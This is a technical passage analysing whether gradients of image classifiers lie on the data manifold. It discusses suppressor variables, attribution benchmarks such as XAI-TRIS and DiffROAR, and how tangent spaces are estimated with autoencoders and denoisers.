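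As on the concentric spheres, the ideal gradient depends on the nearest points of the other class. For a 1 in the first place, these are the four examples with a −1 in one of the other places, each at a distance of √2. The example with a −1 in the first place is further away, at a distance of 2. Averaging the directions away from the four nearest points gives a gradient proportional to

(1, ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0).

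Relative to its gradient at the occupied place, the ideal classifier thus leaks a quarter as much into each unoccupied place as the maximum-margin network does. It leaks more as the noise increases, because the signal's place becomes harder to identify. When the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the ideal gradient at an unoccupied place is 77% as large as at the occupied one. Training with heavy random noise could therefore leave much more leakage than adversarial training does, even though both are ways to make a network robust.

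## Images with a known irrelevant part

The null block of BlockMNIST has nothing to do with the label, but the gradients of standard networks highlight it anyway. Srinivas and colleagues claim that the gradient of an ideal (Bayes-optimal) classifier would not highlight such a region. This classifier computes the probability of every label from the exact distribution of images in each class. According to their Theorem 2, its gradient lies on the signal manifold, the part of the data manifold that carries information about the label. They also hypothesise that a gradient looks meaningful to people exactly when it lies on the signal manifold, and that robust training gives the gradients of ordinary networks a similar property.

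The theorem needs a stronger assumption than the one stated, because an irrelevant part of an image can help a classifier interpret the relevant part. Even the ideal gradient then points partly at the irrelevant part.

### Splitting an image into signal and distractor

Srinivas and colleagues split each image x into a signal and a distractor using a mask m(x), which assigns a 1 or a 0 to every pixel and may differ between images. The signal is the image multiplied pixel by pixel by m(x), and the distractor is the image multiplied in the same way by 1 − m(x). The distractor must have the same distribution in every class. Many masks can meet this requirement, so Srinivas and colleagues choose the one that assigns the fewest pixels to the signal on average.

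One example is a set of photos of cats and dogs taken against the same range of backgrounds, where the animal is the signal and the background is the distractor. Strictly speaking, the mask that removes the animal can't follow its outline, because the cat- or dog-shaped hole would still reveal the label. The mask has to cover a larger region whose shape doesn't depend on the class.

The split between signal and distractor is sometimes trivial. In ordinary MNIST, the digit fills the informative part of the image and the rest is black, so there is no distractor. A dataset with many diverse classes may not have one either. For example, if it mixes everyday photographs with pictures of deep space, even the background depends on the class, so no part of the image is independent of the label. In both cases, the signal manifold is the whole data manifold, and the theorem doesn't determine which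 pixels the gradient should highlight.

### How the proof works

For equally common classes, Bayes' rule gives the gradient of the ideal classifier's log-probability for class i:

∇ log p(i | x) = ∇ log p(x | i) − Σⱼ p(j | x) ∇ log p(x | j).

The proof in the supplement has two steps.

1. Each ∇ log p(x | j) is tangent to the data manifold, so any weighted sum of them is too. (The densities have to exist off the manifold for these gradients to make sense, so the paper assumes slightly perturbed data.)
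2. Now keep only the distractor pixels. The distractor doesn't depend on the label, so the proof writes the distractor part of every class's gradient as the same vector, d(x). The probabilities p(j | x) add up to 1, which leaves d(x) − d(x) = 0.

Step 1 assumes that the classes share a manifold. The classes in the concentric spheres dataset don't, and the ideal gradient there is perpendicular to the data. The suppressor example below shows a separate problem with Step 2.

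### Digits with an added letter

Srinivas and colleagues tested the idea on images laid out like BlockMNIST's, but with the same letter A in every image instead of the patch of lines.

They trained one ResNet-18 for nine epochs in the ordinary way and another with adversarial training, using 10 steps of projected gradient descent and a perturbation length drawn at random from 1, 4 and 8. They then added random noise to only the digit or only the letter and compared how much the output changed in each case, at several noise levels.

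The standard network reacted less to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for the robust network. The paper plots the ratios without stating their values. It also shows the robust network's gradients, which Srinivas and colleagues describe as perceptually aligned.

This supports the hypothesis that robust networks are relatively insensitive to distractors, but it can't separate the signal manifold from the data manifold. The letter's shape never changes, so any noise on it takes the image off both manifolds. A network could pass the test by ignoring unrealistic changes in general. If the letter came in many typefaces, chosen independently of the digit, one could change its typeface smoothly. This would move the image along the data manifold but off the signal manifold, and the theorem predicts that an ideal classifier wouldn't react to it.

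### A suppressor variable

A suppressor variable contains no information about the label by itself but helps prediction by cancelling noise in another input. Srinivas and colleagues don't consider such variables, but a short calculation can test their theorem with one.

Let the label y be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the two inputs be

x₁ = y + n₁ and x₂ = n₂,

where n₁ and n₂ are normally distributed noise with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.8. The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The second input is pure noise and independent of the label, so the mask definition makes x₁ the signal and x₂ the distractor. No smaller signal is possible, because the two inputs together do depend on the label.

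But x₂ reveals much of the noise in x₁. The best guess of n₁ is 0.8x₂, and subtracting it reduces the variance of the noise from 1 to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The ideal classifier therefore uses the sign of x₁ − 0.8x₂, and its gradient is proportional to (1, −0.8). Using both inputs raises the best accuracy from Φ(1) ≈ 84% with x₁ alone to Φ(1/0.6) ≈ 95%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The distractor accounts for 39% of the ideal gradient's squared length, although under Theorem 2 it should account for none. This happens because x₂ helps indicate how much of x₁ is noise. If x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ is unknown, the probability that the label is 1 is 73%. That probability rises to 94% if x₂ = 0 and falls to 16% if x₂ = 1, because most of the 0.5 is then probably noise.

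Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) give the general formula in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. If the noise has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, the ideal weights are proportional to (1, −cs₁/s₂). They conclude that the ideal classifier's gradient gives importance to an input unrelated to the label. That importance can exceed the signal's, as in this example, where the weight of x₂ is −2.4 if x₂ varies a third as much as the noise in x₁.

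The next table varies the correlation and keeps both variances at 1. Accuracy without x₂ is always 84.1%.

| Correlation | Accuracy with both inputs | Share of the gradient's squared length on x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 85.3% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 87.6% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 95.2% | 39% |
| 0.95 | 99.9% | 47% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the distractor accounts for a fifth of the gradient's squared length but improves accuracy by only 3.5 percentage points, so a small benefit to accuracy doesn't imply a small effect on the gradient.

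Projecting the gradient onto the tangent space, as Anders and colleagues recommend, wouldn't change the gradient. The data fill the whole plane, so every direction is tangent and the fraction of the gradient in tangent space is 1.

### The assumption that the proof needs

Write s for the signal and t for the distractor. The log-density of class j splits into two terms:

log p(s, t | j) = log p(t | j) + log p(s | t, j).

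The mask definition makes the first term the same for every class. But the second term also depends on t, and the definition lets that dependence differ between classes. In the example, the distractor parts of the two class gradients at (0, 0) are −2.2 and 2.2, so there is no common d(x) to cancel.

The distractor part of the ideal gradient is zero everywhere only if the distractor t adds no information about the label once the signal s is known. Independence between t and the label doesn't guarantee this by itself, but it does if s and t are also independent within each class. The constant letter A meets both conditions because it doesn't vary.

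Srinivas and colleagues make the same mistake when they argue that a linear model's squared error is lowest if every input uncorrelated with the label has weight zero. In the example, x₂ is uncorrelated with the label, but the least-squares weights are (0.74, −0.59), with a mean squared error of 0.26. Forcing the second weight to zero raises the error to 0.50.

They suggest that a more general definition could use subspaces instead of masks. The theorem might then hold, because one could define the signal as the combination x₁ − 0.8x₂. But this signal would include a pixel that is independent of the label, so the theorem would no longer imply that the gradient highlights only informative pixels.

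Suppressors can plausibly occur in photographs. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) gives the example of a background that reveals the lighting. A classifier can use it to correct the object's brightness, even if the lighting is unrelated to the object's class.

### Noise training and suppressors

Suppose we train on the same two inputs with extra independent noise of variance σ² added to each. The ideal weights for the noisy data are proportional to (1 + σ², −0.8). With σ = 1, the gradient is proportional to (1, −0.4), and the distractor's share of its squared length falls from 39% to 14%. Accuracy on clean data also falls, from 95% to 92%.

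Here, training with noise turns the gradient towards the signal by moving the classifier away from the ideal one for clean data. A robust network whose gradient highlights only the object may therefore be ignoring useful information in the background. In the ten-coordinate example, noise instead turned the ideal gradient away from the signal.

### A linear benchmark with suppressors

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, extended the two-input example to images of 8 by 8 pixels. Each image is a weighted sum

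x = λ₁ay + λ₂dρ + λ₃η,

where y is the label, 1 or −1, and ρ is a normally distributed random number unrelated to it. The signal pattern a has one blob in the upper left corner and one in the lower left. The distractor pattern d has blobs in the upper left and upper right. The last term, η, is noise that is correlated across pixels.

In the upper left corner, the signal and distractor overlap. The upper right corner contains no signal, but it reveals ρ, so a classifier can use it to remove the distractor from the upper left. Any importance a method gives to the right half of the image counts as an error.

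The experiment used 100 generated datasets of 1,000 images for each of five signal strengths. The classifiers trained on them were linear, which is ideal for data of this form if they learn the right weights. Accuracy was nearly perfect at the highest signal strength. The main score was the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen signal pixel above a randomly chosen non-signal pixel, so chance level is 0.5.

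The plain gradient, which here is just the list of weights, gave significant importance to the upper right corner even at the highest signal strength. But it still had the third-best score among the neural-network methods on maps for individual images. The paper plots its scores without giving the numbers.

PatternNet and PatternAttribution did better on individual images. Both build on the activation pattern, which replaces each weight with the covariance between its input and the model's output. In the two-input example, the covariance between x₂ and x₁ − 0.8x₂ is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, so the suppressor gets no importance. At the highest signal strength, pattern-based methods scored close to perfect for whole datasets.

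LIME and permutation importance both levelled off at about 0.6. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs near one image, while permutation importance shuffles one pixel's values across images and measures the loss of accuracy.

In a second experiment, Wilming and colleagues removed the lower left blob, so the distractor covered the whole signal. The classifiers then had to rely more on the upper right corner. Accuracy fell slightly, but the proportion of signal pixels among the highest-ranked pixels fell sharply for the methods that highlight suppressors.

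### Planted shapes on three kinds of background

*XAI-TRIS* extends the idea to non-linear tasks and images of 64 by 64 pixels. The signal is a T or an L made of four square blocks. The background is either independent noise in every pixel ("white"), noise smoothed over about ten pixels ("correlated"), or a grey ImageNet photograph. There are four tasks:

- **Linear:** a T near the top left or an L near the bottom right, added to the background.
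- **Multiplicative:** the same shapes, but they scale the background's brightness instead of adding to it.
- **Rigid:** a T or an L at a random position and rotation.
- **XOR:** both shapes in every image, each either brighter or darker than the background. The label depends on whether the two match.

Smoothing turns background pixels into suppressors, because the pixels just outside a shape can then be used to estimate the background brightness behind it. This isn't possible with white noise, where pixels are uncorrelated. For the linear task, Theorem 2 should therefore hold on white-noise backgrounds and fail on correlated ones.

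Clark and colleagues trained a linear model, a fully connected network and a convolutional network on 40,000 images per dataset. They set the shape's weight α separately for each task and background, so that average accuracy reached at least 80%. The table gives the values for the convolutional network.

| Task | White: α | White: accuracy | Correlated: α | Correlated: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
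| Linear | 0.03 | 90.1% | 0.02 | 99.9% |
| Multiplicative | 0.64 | 100.0% | 0.04 | 98.5% |
| Rigid | 0.575 | 100.0% | 0.375 | 100.0% |
| XOR | 0.1 | 100.0% | 0.1 | 100.0% |

On the linear task, the shape was fainter on the correlated background, but accuracy was higher. This is expected if the network estimates the background from neighbouring pixels and subtracts it.

They then compared the attributions from 16 methods with the known position of the shapes. They measured the share of the attribution that falls on the shapes and the earth mover's distance, which is how far the attribution would have to move across the image to match them. In most cases, scores were lower on correlated backgrounds than on white ones, and no method was best throughout. PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well on the linear task but poorly on many of the others. *EXACT* (2024), a benchmarking platform that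 reuses the data, also attributes the lower scores to suppressors.

Suppressors may not explain the whole drop, which was clearest on the rigid task. There, the ratio of shape weight to background weight was more than twice as high on white backgrounds, and a fainter shape is harder to highlight whatever the background. The XOR task is a fairer comparison because it used the same α for both backgrounds. The rigid task also allows feature leakage, since a shape can appear almost anywhere, so attribution outside the shape has at least two possible causes.

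Clark and colleagues compared attribution methods with edge detectors, which use the image but not the classifier. On correlated backgrounds, a Laplace filter, which compares each pixel with its neighbours, outperformed nearly all the attribution methods on the rigid and XOR tasks. A method can therefore score well on these tasks without using the classifier.

Plain gradients were among the 16 methods, but their scores appear only as box plots in an appendix and are not discussed separately. The benchmark therefore offers little precise evidence about the gradient.

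### Should an explanation show a suppressor?

These benchmarks count a highlighted suppressor as a mistake because Wilming and colleagues consider an input important only if it is statistically associated with the label. In their medical example, a blood marker indicates a disease, and its normal level differs between the sexes, although the disease is equally common in both. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex. A clinician who sees that sex influenced the prediction may wrongly conclude that sex is a risk factor.

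Arguably, the explanation should also show this influence, since the model uses the patient's sex. An auditor checking for discrimination or an engineer would want to know about it. In the two-input example, the classifier with weights (1, −0.8) is 95% accurate as long as the noise in the two inputs stays correlated. If the correlation disappears after deployment, accuracy falls to 78%, below the 84% of a classifier that ignores x₂. An explanation that gives x₂ no importance would hide this weakness.

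Wilming and colleagues accept that finding influential inputs can help with debugging, but argue that looking at the model alone is not enough, because correlated inputs don't vary independently in real data, and a method that changes one at a time tests the model on unrealistic inputs. They suggest combining the two approaches, for example by showing only inputs that both influence the model and are associated with the label. This would keep clinicians from being misled by inputs that aren't associated with the label, but it would also hide those inputs from engineers, who need to see them when debugging.

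As with feature leakage, the disagreement is largely about what an explanation should show. The gradient (1, −0.8) is misleading only if we take it to show where the information about the label is, which is the interpretation of the ideal gradient in Theorem 2.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, adapt the activation pattern to non-linear models. Their method, PatternLocal, takes a linear approximation of the model around one image, from either the gradient or LIME, and uses the statistics of the data to convert its weights into a pattern. They report that PatternLocal consistently beat other methods on XAI-TRIS after extensive tuning of its settings. Plain gradients may therefore contain the information needed to locate the signal, if we also know how the inputs vary together.

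In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested how much suppressors matter in photographs. They made three training sets from 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was informative. In the second, it appeared on half the pictures of each animal, so it was uninformative but could act as a suppressor where it overlapped the animal. The third had no watermarks.

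The networks learned to use the informative watermark. Those trained on the first set ranked a random dog photograph as more dog-like than a random cat photograph with probability 0.92 on similar test images, but with probability 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes. For networks trained on the second set, the probability was about 0.89 on both kinds of test image.

The attributions depended little on whether the watermark had been informative during training. For five methods, including Integrated Gradients, Clark and colleagues measured the average importance inside the watermark's area relative to the whole image. The watermark's informativeness during training explained at most 3% of the variation in this ratio, while its presence in the test image explained more than 45%. Attributions highlighted the watermark even for networks trained without watermarks, and the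 maps resembled the output of an edge detector.

A highlighted background object is thus weak evidence that the network uses it, either as a clue to the label or as a suppressor. Part of the effect seems to come from the pixel values, because the watermark received much less importance when Clark and colleagues encoded bright pixels as small numbers. The plain gradient wasn't among the five methods, and it could behave quite differently on the watermarks because, unlike Integrated Gradients, it doesn't multiply by the pixel values.

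## Natural images, where the tangent space must be estimated

Researchers who study real photographs have to estimate the tangent space from a model trained on the images. For standard classifiers on CIFAR-10, published estimates differ on whether the gradient lies closer to the tangent space than a random direction does.

### Photographs replaced by their reconstructions

Bordt and colleagues passed each image through a convolutional autoencoder and used the reconstructions, with their original labels, as the dataset. They computed the tangent spaces by differentiating the decoder. They did this for CIFAR-10, for chest X-rays with and without pneumonia, and for photographs of retinas with and without damage from diabetes.

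These tangent spaces are exact for the reconstructions, as on MNIST32. They become estimates if one applies the result to the original photographs or trains the classifier on them.

It isn't clear whether the CIFAR-10 classifier was trained on the original photographs or on their reconstructions. The main text describes training on the reconstructions, but the appendix reports an accuracy of 94.1% without naming the test images. That is about what this kind of network reaches on the originals, and it would be surprisingly high for the reconstructions, which the user study introduced as "blurry". A classifier trained on the originals could rely on detail that the decoder can't produce, and any sensitivity to that detail would count as off-manifold.

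The table lists the sizes, the baseline that follows from them, and the approximate range of the plots in which Bordt and colleagues (2023) compared standard and robust gradients.

| Dataset | k | d | √(k/d) | Printed baseline | Range of plotted fractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 144 | 3,072 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.15–0.50 |
| Chest X-rays | 7,168 | 57,344 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.15–0.40 |
| Retinas | 6,272 | 150,528 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15–0.50 |

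They report that standard gradients beat the random baseline on all three datasets, and that adversarial training raised the fraction further. For photographs, they give means only for the CIFAR-10 images in the user study, which came from a pool of just 15 cases. The means are 0.27 for the standard gradient and 0.43 for Input × Gradient.

A fraction of 0.27 means that 7% of the gradient's squared length lies in the tangent space, compared with 5% for a random direction. The standard gradient's share was about ten times that of a random direction on MNIST32, but is only about one and a half times here.

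The papers show the fractions for robust models only as curves. Even a value at the top of the plots, about 0.50, would leave three quarters of a gradient's squared length outside the estimated tangent space. Adversarial training moves the gradients towards that space, but most of their squared length stays outside it.

### The baseline for the X-rays

The printed chance baseline for the X-rays doesn't match the printed sizes, which give √(7168/57344) ≈ 0.35. If 0.35 is correct, most of the plotted range lies below chance, and the claim that the standard gradient beats chance on every dataset probably fails for the X-rays.

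The printed 0.20 would be correct if each grey image had been copied into three colour channels, which would make d = 172,032. This is plausible because the classifier started from a network trained on colour photographs.

Copying still leaves the baseline uncertain, because every tangent direction then changes the three channels equally. The baseline is 0.20 for a gradient whose three channels are unrelated to each other and 0.35 for one whose channels agree. The right value lies between these and depends on how strongly the classifier responds to colour.

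### What the autoencoder's code can represent

The autoencoder's architecture determines these values of k. The X-ray code has 8 numbers for every block of 8 by 8 pixels, so the baseline is √(8/64) ≈ 0.35 whatever the X-rays show. The retina code also has 8 numbers per block, but a colour block has 192 values, so the baseline is √(8/192) ≈ 0.20. Doubling the width and height of the images would quadruple k, even though the lungs and retinas would not vary in four times as many ways.

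The code also represents some kinds of change better than others. Shamir and colleagues note that image compression works mainly by discarding some high spatial frequencies, which are patterns that alternate over a few pixels. The decoder's tangent directions are therefore probably mostly smooth, so any smooth gradient would score well, whether or not it follows the shape of a lung.

The comparison of attribution methods fits this explanation. SmoothGrad had the highest fractions on the X-rays, the retinal images and a set of enlarged handwritten characters. Its averaging tends to remove pixel-level noise, so it could raise the fraction just by making the gradient smoother.

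Blurring a random direction and computing its fraction would test this. If blurred noise had as high a fraction as a robust gradient, we would learn little about the manifold of X-rays from the measurement.

### Adversarial perturbations on photographs

Shamir and colleagues made similar estimates in 2021 for adversarial perturbations instead of gradients. They attacked correctly classified test images with an iterated attack that limits the perturbation's length, and projected the resulting perturbations onto a tangent space estimated with an autoencoder. The autoencoder's codes had 16 numbers for MNIST, 128 for CIFAR-10 and 3,584 for ImageNet. They trained the CIFAR-10 autoencoder only on planes and cars, and the ImageNet autoencoder only on goldfish and white sharks.

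They report the average ratio of the perturbation's length to the length of its projection. The table converts this ratio into a fraction, which may slightly understate the mean fraction. It also shows how much of the perturbation's effect on the class scores remained when they applied only the on-manifold part.

| Dataset | Random baseline | Fraction of perturbation on manifold | Effect of on-manifold part | Effect expected by chance |
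|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.14 | 0.27 | 8% | 2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 4% | 4% |
| ImageNet | 0.15 | 0.18 | 2% | 2% |

The last column is k/d. If the classifier is nearly linear close to the image and the perturbation follows the classifier's gradient, k/d is the average share of the perturbation's effect that would come from its on-manifold part if the gradient were unrelated to the tangent space.

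Shamir and colleagues conclude that the networks mainly use off-manifold perturbations to change the class. This is true, but on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet we would expect the same of a direction unrelated to the estimated manifold. On MNIST, the perturbations lie along the manifold more than random directions would.

Confining the attack to the tangent space increased the distance it had to move the image 3.6-fold on MNIST, 6.2-fold on CIFAR-10 and 5.7-fold on ImageNet. For a linear classifier with a gradient unrelated to the tangent space, the typical factors would be 7, 4.9 and 6.5. The increases on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet therefore don't show that those classifiers' gradients point off the manifold much more than an unrelated gradient would.

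Another weakness of the estimate is that it gives the tangent space at the reconstruction, while the attack starts from the photograph. On CIFAR-10, the average distance between the two was 7.88, about 26 times the length of a typical successful perturbation. The paper also gives a mean squared error of 0.0001, which would imply a distance of only 0.55 if averaged over pixels in the usual way, but even that is nearly twice the length of the perturbation. If the manifold curves noticeably between the two images, the photograph's own tangent space could point in quite different directions.

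### Sensitivity on and off the estimated manifold

Srinivas and colleagues measured how strongly classifiers react to random changes on and off an estimated manifold. They trained an autoencoder with 128 latent dimensions on CIFAR-10 and used it to estimate a 128-dimensional tangent space at each image. They then projected random noise onto either the tangent space or the directions perpendicular to it, and measured how much perturbations of the same length changed the classifier's output.

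The classifiers were ResNet-18 networks trained with a penalty on the gradient's length, with random noise, or adversarially. For each method, they varied the strength of the robust training and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. All three methods gave the same sequence:

1. With little or no robust training, the networks reacted more to off-manifold changes than to on-manifold ones.
2. As the robust training got stronger, off-manifold sensitivity fell steadily while on-manifold sensitivity hardly changed. Off-manifold sensitivity eventually became the smaller of the two.
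3. With still stronger training, on-manifold sensitivity fell too, and accuracy fell steeply with it.

They call these regimes weak, Bayes-aligned and excessive robustness. The sequence agrees with their argument about the gradient penalty.

The comparison used to call a gradient "Bayes-aligned" doesn't require it to lie close to the tangent space. If a network is equally sensitive to small on-manifold and off-manifold perturbations of equal length, the fraction of the gradient's length in the tangent space is only at the random baseline, here √(128/3072) ≈ 0.20, or 4% of the squared length. If the network is three times as sensitive to on-manifold perturbations, the fraction is 0.53. The tangent space accounts for half of the squared length only when the network is 4.8 times as sensitive to them. Srinivas and colleagues plot the sensitivities without listing values, so the fraction their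 networks reached is uncertain.

By the same calculation, if standard networks react more to off-manifold changes, the fraction of their gradients in the tangent space is below 0.20, which is worse than chance. Studies disagree on whether the fraction is that low. Shamir and colleagues' perturbations were slightly below chance on CIFAR-10, but Bordt and colleagues found gradients somewhat above chance.

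The difference may come from the training images. A network trained on photographs can learn to use fine texture. An autoencoder that compresses each image to 128 numbers mostly drops that texture, so sensitivity to it is measured as off-manifold. A network trained on reconstructions can't learn to use the missing texture. The experiments also used different classifiers and autoencoders, so this explanation remains untested.

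### Comparing gradients with a diffusion model

Srinivas and colleagues also compared gradients with a diffusion model, which doesn't require a tangent space. The model contains a denoiser D(x, σ), which estimates the clean image from an image x with noise of standard deviation σ. From the denoiser they computed

(D(x, σ) − x) / σ²,

which approximates the gradient of the log-density of noisy images, called the score. It points towards images that are more probable. They used LPIPS, the learned measure of visual difference that Lin and colleagues used for On-Manifold ImageNet, to compare the score with the classifier's gradient.

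On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, the similarity rose as robust training got stronger, peaked at an intermediate strength and then fell. On CIFAR-10, the peak occurred among networks that were accurate and less sensitive off the estimated manifold than on it. These results support a link between robustness and perceptually aligned gradients on photographs, without relying on people to judge pictures by eye.

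The main CIFAR-10 comparison, however, is flawed. Its diffusion model had no class information, so the comparison used the sum of the gradients of all ten logits. That sum is ten times the gradient of the average logit, which is the part of the gradient that has no effect on the predicted probabilities. A second comparison used a class-conditional diffusion model and the gradient of the predicted class's logit alone, and showed no qualitative difference. It is more relevant, although the gradient of a single logit still includes the part that doesn't affect the probabilities.

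### Retraining on the highest- and lowest-ranked pixels

Another approach for photographs is to test whether large gradient entries mark useful pixels. Shah and colleagues developed DiffROAR to do this, extending the remove-and-retrain method.

1. Train a classifier and rank the pixel values of every image by the size of their gradient entries.
2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top k per cent of values in each image and sets the rest to zero. Make another that keeps only the bottom k per cent.
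3. Train a new classifier with the same architecture on each copy, and measure its accuracy on test images masked in the same way.
4. Subtract the accuracy for the bottom-ranked values from the accuracy for the top-ranked ones.

A positive difference means that the top-ranked values are more useful as a group, and a random ranking gives zero on average. Retraining matters because the original classifier was not trained on masked images and might fail on them for that reason alone.

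The four datasets were SVHN (photographs of house numbers), Fashion MNIST (small greyscale images of clothing), CIFAR-10, and ImageNet-10, which groups 80,000 ImageNet photographs into ten broad classes. The results are averages over five runs.

| Dataset | Network | Standard gradient | Robust gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Fully connected | Positive | Positive, much larger |
| Fashion MNIST | Fully connected | About the same as a random ranking for most k | Positive |
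| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | Negative below k = 40% | Mostly positive |
| ImageNet-10 | ResNet-18 | Negative below k = 40% | Mostly positive |

On SVHN with k = 10%, the difference was roughly 10 to 30 percentage points higher for robust networks than for standard ones. Stronger adversarial training increased the difference on all four datasets. Replacing the removed values with random noise instead of zeros gave the same results on CIFAR-10, and using the gradient of the loss led to the same conclusions.

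The negative results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10 are the most surprising, because the values with the smallest gradients were the more useful ones there. Shah and colleagues used convolutional networks on exactly the datasets with negative results, so we can't tell from the table whether the images or the architecture caused the difference.

A negative difference also doesn't prove that each top-ranked pixel is uninformative. Suppose an image has six pixels. The three top-ranked pixels are copies of one clue that indicates the right label 80% of the time, and the other three are independent clues that are each right 75% of the time. Keeping the three copies gives an accuracy of 80%, but a majority vote of the other three is right 84% of the time. The difference is negative even though each top-ranked pixel is a better clue by itself than any of the others.

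Neighbouring pixels in photographs are often nearly identical, so a ranking that picks clustered pixels may do worse than one that picks scattered pixels. This redundancy can't easily explain why robust gradients did so much better, unless their top-ranked pixels were less clustered. Shah and colleagues mention an extreme case in which every pixel reveals the label, so no ranking can do better than another.

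They consider another assumption the test's main limitation, namely that the retrained classifiers use the same features as the original one.

Robust gradients score better on both DiffROAR and the fraction in tangent space, but the two metrics measure different properties. A gradient could highlight the right pixels while changing them in an unrealistic pattern. The agreement between the metrics suggests that robust training improves gradients on photographs in more than one way, but it doesn't independently confirm that the gradients lie along the manifold.

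### How missing texture can reverse a result

Dropping fine texture doesn't just add random error to the fraction. It can make a fall look like a rise.

Suppose the true tangent space has two parts, one for large-scale changes such as shape and lighting and one for realistic texture, and the autoencoder captures only the first. The table splits the squared length of a gradient into these two parts and a truly off-manifold part. Suppose also that robust training removes nine tenths of the texture part and leaves the other two unchanged.

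| | Large-scale part | Texture part | Off-manifold part | True fraction | Estimated fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Robust | 3 | 0.3 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

The estimated fraction rises from 0.55 to 0.64 while the true fraction falls from 0.77 to 0.67. These numbers are invented, but the assumption behind them is plausible, because texture changes pixels only slightly and a small perturbation can imitate it. The same effect could partly explain the rise that Bordt and colleagues found on photographs, if their classifiers learned from the original images. It could also partly explain the falling off-manifold sensitivity in Srinivas and colleagues' experiment.

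One could check this by splitting each gradient by spatial frequency as well as by the estimated tangent space. If robust training reduced sensitivity to all fine patterns equally, including those that never occur in photographs, the reduction alone wouldn't show that the network had learned the manifold's shape.

Missing texture matters particularly in medical images. Early damage from diabetes can appear as tiny dots on the retina, so an autoencoder may blur away the changes that a good classifier needs.

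### Too many directions

An autoencoder can also have too many latent dimensions. Shamir and colleagues warn that their approximation may overestimate k. Adding unrelated directions raises both the fraction and the baseline, but brings them closer together.

For example, suppose that the true manifold of CIFAR-10 has 40 dimensions and the gradient has a true fraction of 0.20, compared with a baseline of 0.11. If an autoencoder finds these 40 directions but adds 104 that are unrelated to the gradient, the estimated fraction is 0.27 and the baseline is 0.22, the same values as for Bordt and colleagues' CIFAR-10 images. The true relationship could therefore be stronger, relative to the baseline, than a modest result like theirs suggests.

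A single value of k may not suit every photograph. A picture of a clear sky can change realistically in fewer ways than a picture of a crowd, and different classes may lie on separate manifolds with different dimensions. An autoencoder with a fixed code size assigns the same number of directions to every photograph, unless the experimenter discards directions that barely change the image.

### Estimating the dimension with a denoiser

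A diffusion model offers another way to estimate the tangent space. Adding a little noise u to an image on a flat manifold gives a noisy image x. A good denoiser D, applied at noise level σ, removes the off-manifold part of the noise, u_off, because clean images never vary in those directions. It mostly keeps the on-manifold part, because moving along the manifold gives another realistic image. D(x, σ) − x is therefore approximately −u_off. Repeating this for many noisy copies of the image gives vectors that span the off-manifold directions, and the directions orthogonal to them form the estimated tangent space.

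The denoiser's Jacobian contains the same information. It leaves small changes along the manifold nearly intact and shrinks small changes off the manifold to almost nothing, so its trace estimates k.

For photographs, the estimated dimension depends on the noise level σ. If clean images are normally distributed with standard deviation s along some direction, the best denoiser multiplies a change in that direction by s²/(s² + σ²). The estimated dimension is the sum of these factors over all directions. For example, images with 3,072 coordinates might have 40 directions with s = 1 (large-scale changes), 400 with s = 0.1 (texture) and 2,632 with s = 0.01 (camera noise).

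| Noise level σ | Estimated dimension |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80 |
| 0.03 | 670 |
| 0.003 | 2,854 |

None of these values is wrong. Heavy noise hides the texture, while very light noise leaves even the camera's own noise visible. This matches the rising count in *Score-based generative models learn manifold-like structures with constrained mixing*. Any estimate for photographs should therefore come with the size of the smallest change it counts.

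Methods based on distances between images have a similar problem. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* estimates about 20 and 45 dimensions, far below the thousands of latent numbers in the autoencoders for X-rays, retinas and ImageNet. These estimates describe how the available images vary at the distances between neighbours, where fine texture may contribute little.

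The set of inputs that a classifier assigns to a class is much larger than the set of real photographs in that class. If the classifier's output is continuous and it gives an input a 95% probability of being a dog, any sufficiently small change to the input's pixels leaves that probability above 90%. The set of inputs classified as "dog" with more than 90% probability therefore has the full dimension d of the input space. An adversarial perturbation can move an image into this set without bringing it near a real picture of a dog.

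Srinivas and colleagues had a suitable denoiser for CIFAR-10, but they used it only for the score and took their tangent spaces from an autoencoder. Computing the fraction with tangent spaces from each model would show how much their results depend on which one is used.

### The test that seems to be missing

No published study seems to have taken images whose exact tangent space is known, estimated that space as if they were photographs, and compared the results for classifier gradients. Some experiments come close. On FONTS, Stutz and colleagues replaced the drawing program with learned generators, but they compared attacks and training results, not tangent spaces. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* checks its estimates of tangent directions on images with known factors, but it relies on closely spaced neighbouring images, which photographs don't have. The ten repetitions of the MNIST32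 experiment used different autoencoders, but each autoencoder generated its own dataset, so each tangent space was exact for its own images.

MNIST32 already contains what such a study needs:

1. Give a second researcher the images and labels, but not the decoder or the latent codes.
2. Let the researcher train autoencoders with, for example, 5, 10, 20 and 50 latent numbers, and estimate the tangent space at each test image.
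3. Compute the fraction for the same standard and robust classifiers with the exact tangent space and with every estimate.
4. Check whether the estimates reproduce the exact means of 0.31 and 0.68, and whether they rank individual images in the same order.

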